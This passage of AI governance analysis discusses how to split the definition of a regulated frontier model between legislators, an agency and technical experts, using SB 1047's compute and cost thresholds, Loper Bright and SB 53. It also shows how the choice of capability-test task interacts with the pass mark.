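No single body is good at every part of the proposal. Legislators have the best claim to decide which dangers justify legal duties, an agency can revise a number more quickly, and engineers know more about counting operations. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes combining a broad definition in a statute with a more detailed one from an agency as the best of both worlds. President Biden's executive order similarly described dangerous models in general terms and instructed the Commerce Department to specify the technical conditions.

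A split can fail if the legislature writes the wrong part into the statute. The final version of SB 1047 would have let a state agency change the compute threshold from 2027 but kept the $100 million minimum training cost in the statute. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $112 million. If the agency had lowered the threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP, the law would have added only models trained with more than about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, because the others would have cost less than $100 million.

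The law also has to be clear about which changes the agency can make. In 2010 the US Energy Department defined the term "small electric motors" in an energy efficiency law to include motors of up to three horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above one horsepower was too powerful to count as small. The department won in 2011, but since *Loper Bright* a court would decide the meaning for itself. Similarly, an agency with power only to update a compute threshold might lose in court if it added a capability test.

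For this proposal, the legislature could define the harm the law is meant to prevent. SB 53 already does this for catastrophic risk, which includes a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people by helping somebody make a biological weapon. The agency would set the compute threshold and the pass mark for the capability test. A technical body would choose the test's tasks and write the rule for counting compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests that such a rule is badly needed, since it found no agreed standard for measuring training compute.

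The agency sets the pass mark and the technical body picks the tasks, but the choice of task can determine whether any model could reach the pass mark. Suppose the agency decides that a model counts as dangerous if novices complete a laboratory task twice as often with its help as with an internet search alone. If the technical body picks a task that 30% of novices can do without the model, the model has to raise their success rate to 60%. If it picks one that 60% can already do, the model would have to raise the rate to 120%, so no model could count as dangerous.

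The agency would therefore need to approve the tasks and the pass mark together, after trying both on models whose abilities it already knows. It should also be able to write a temporary counting rule or test if the technical body misses a deadline.
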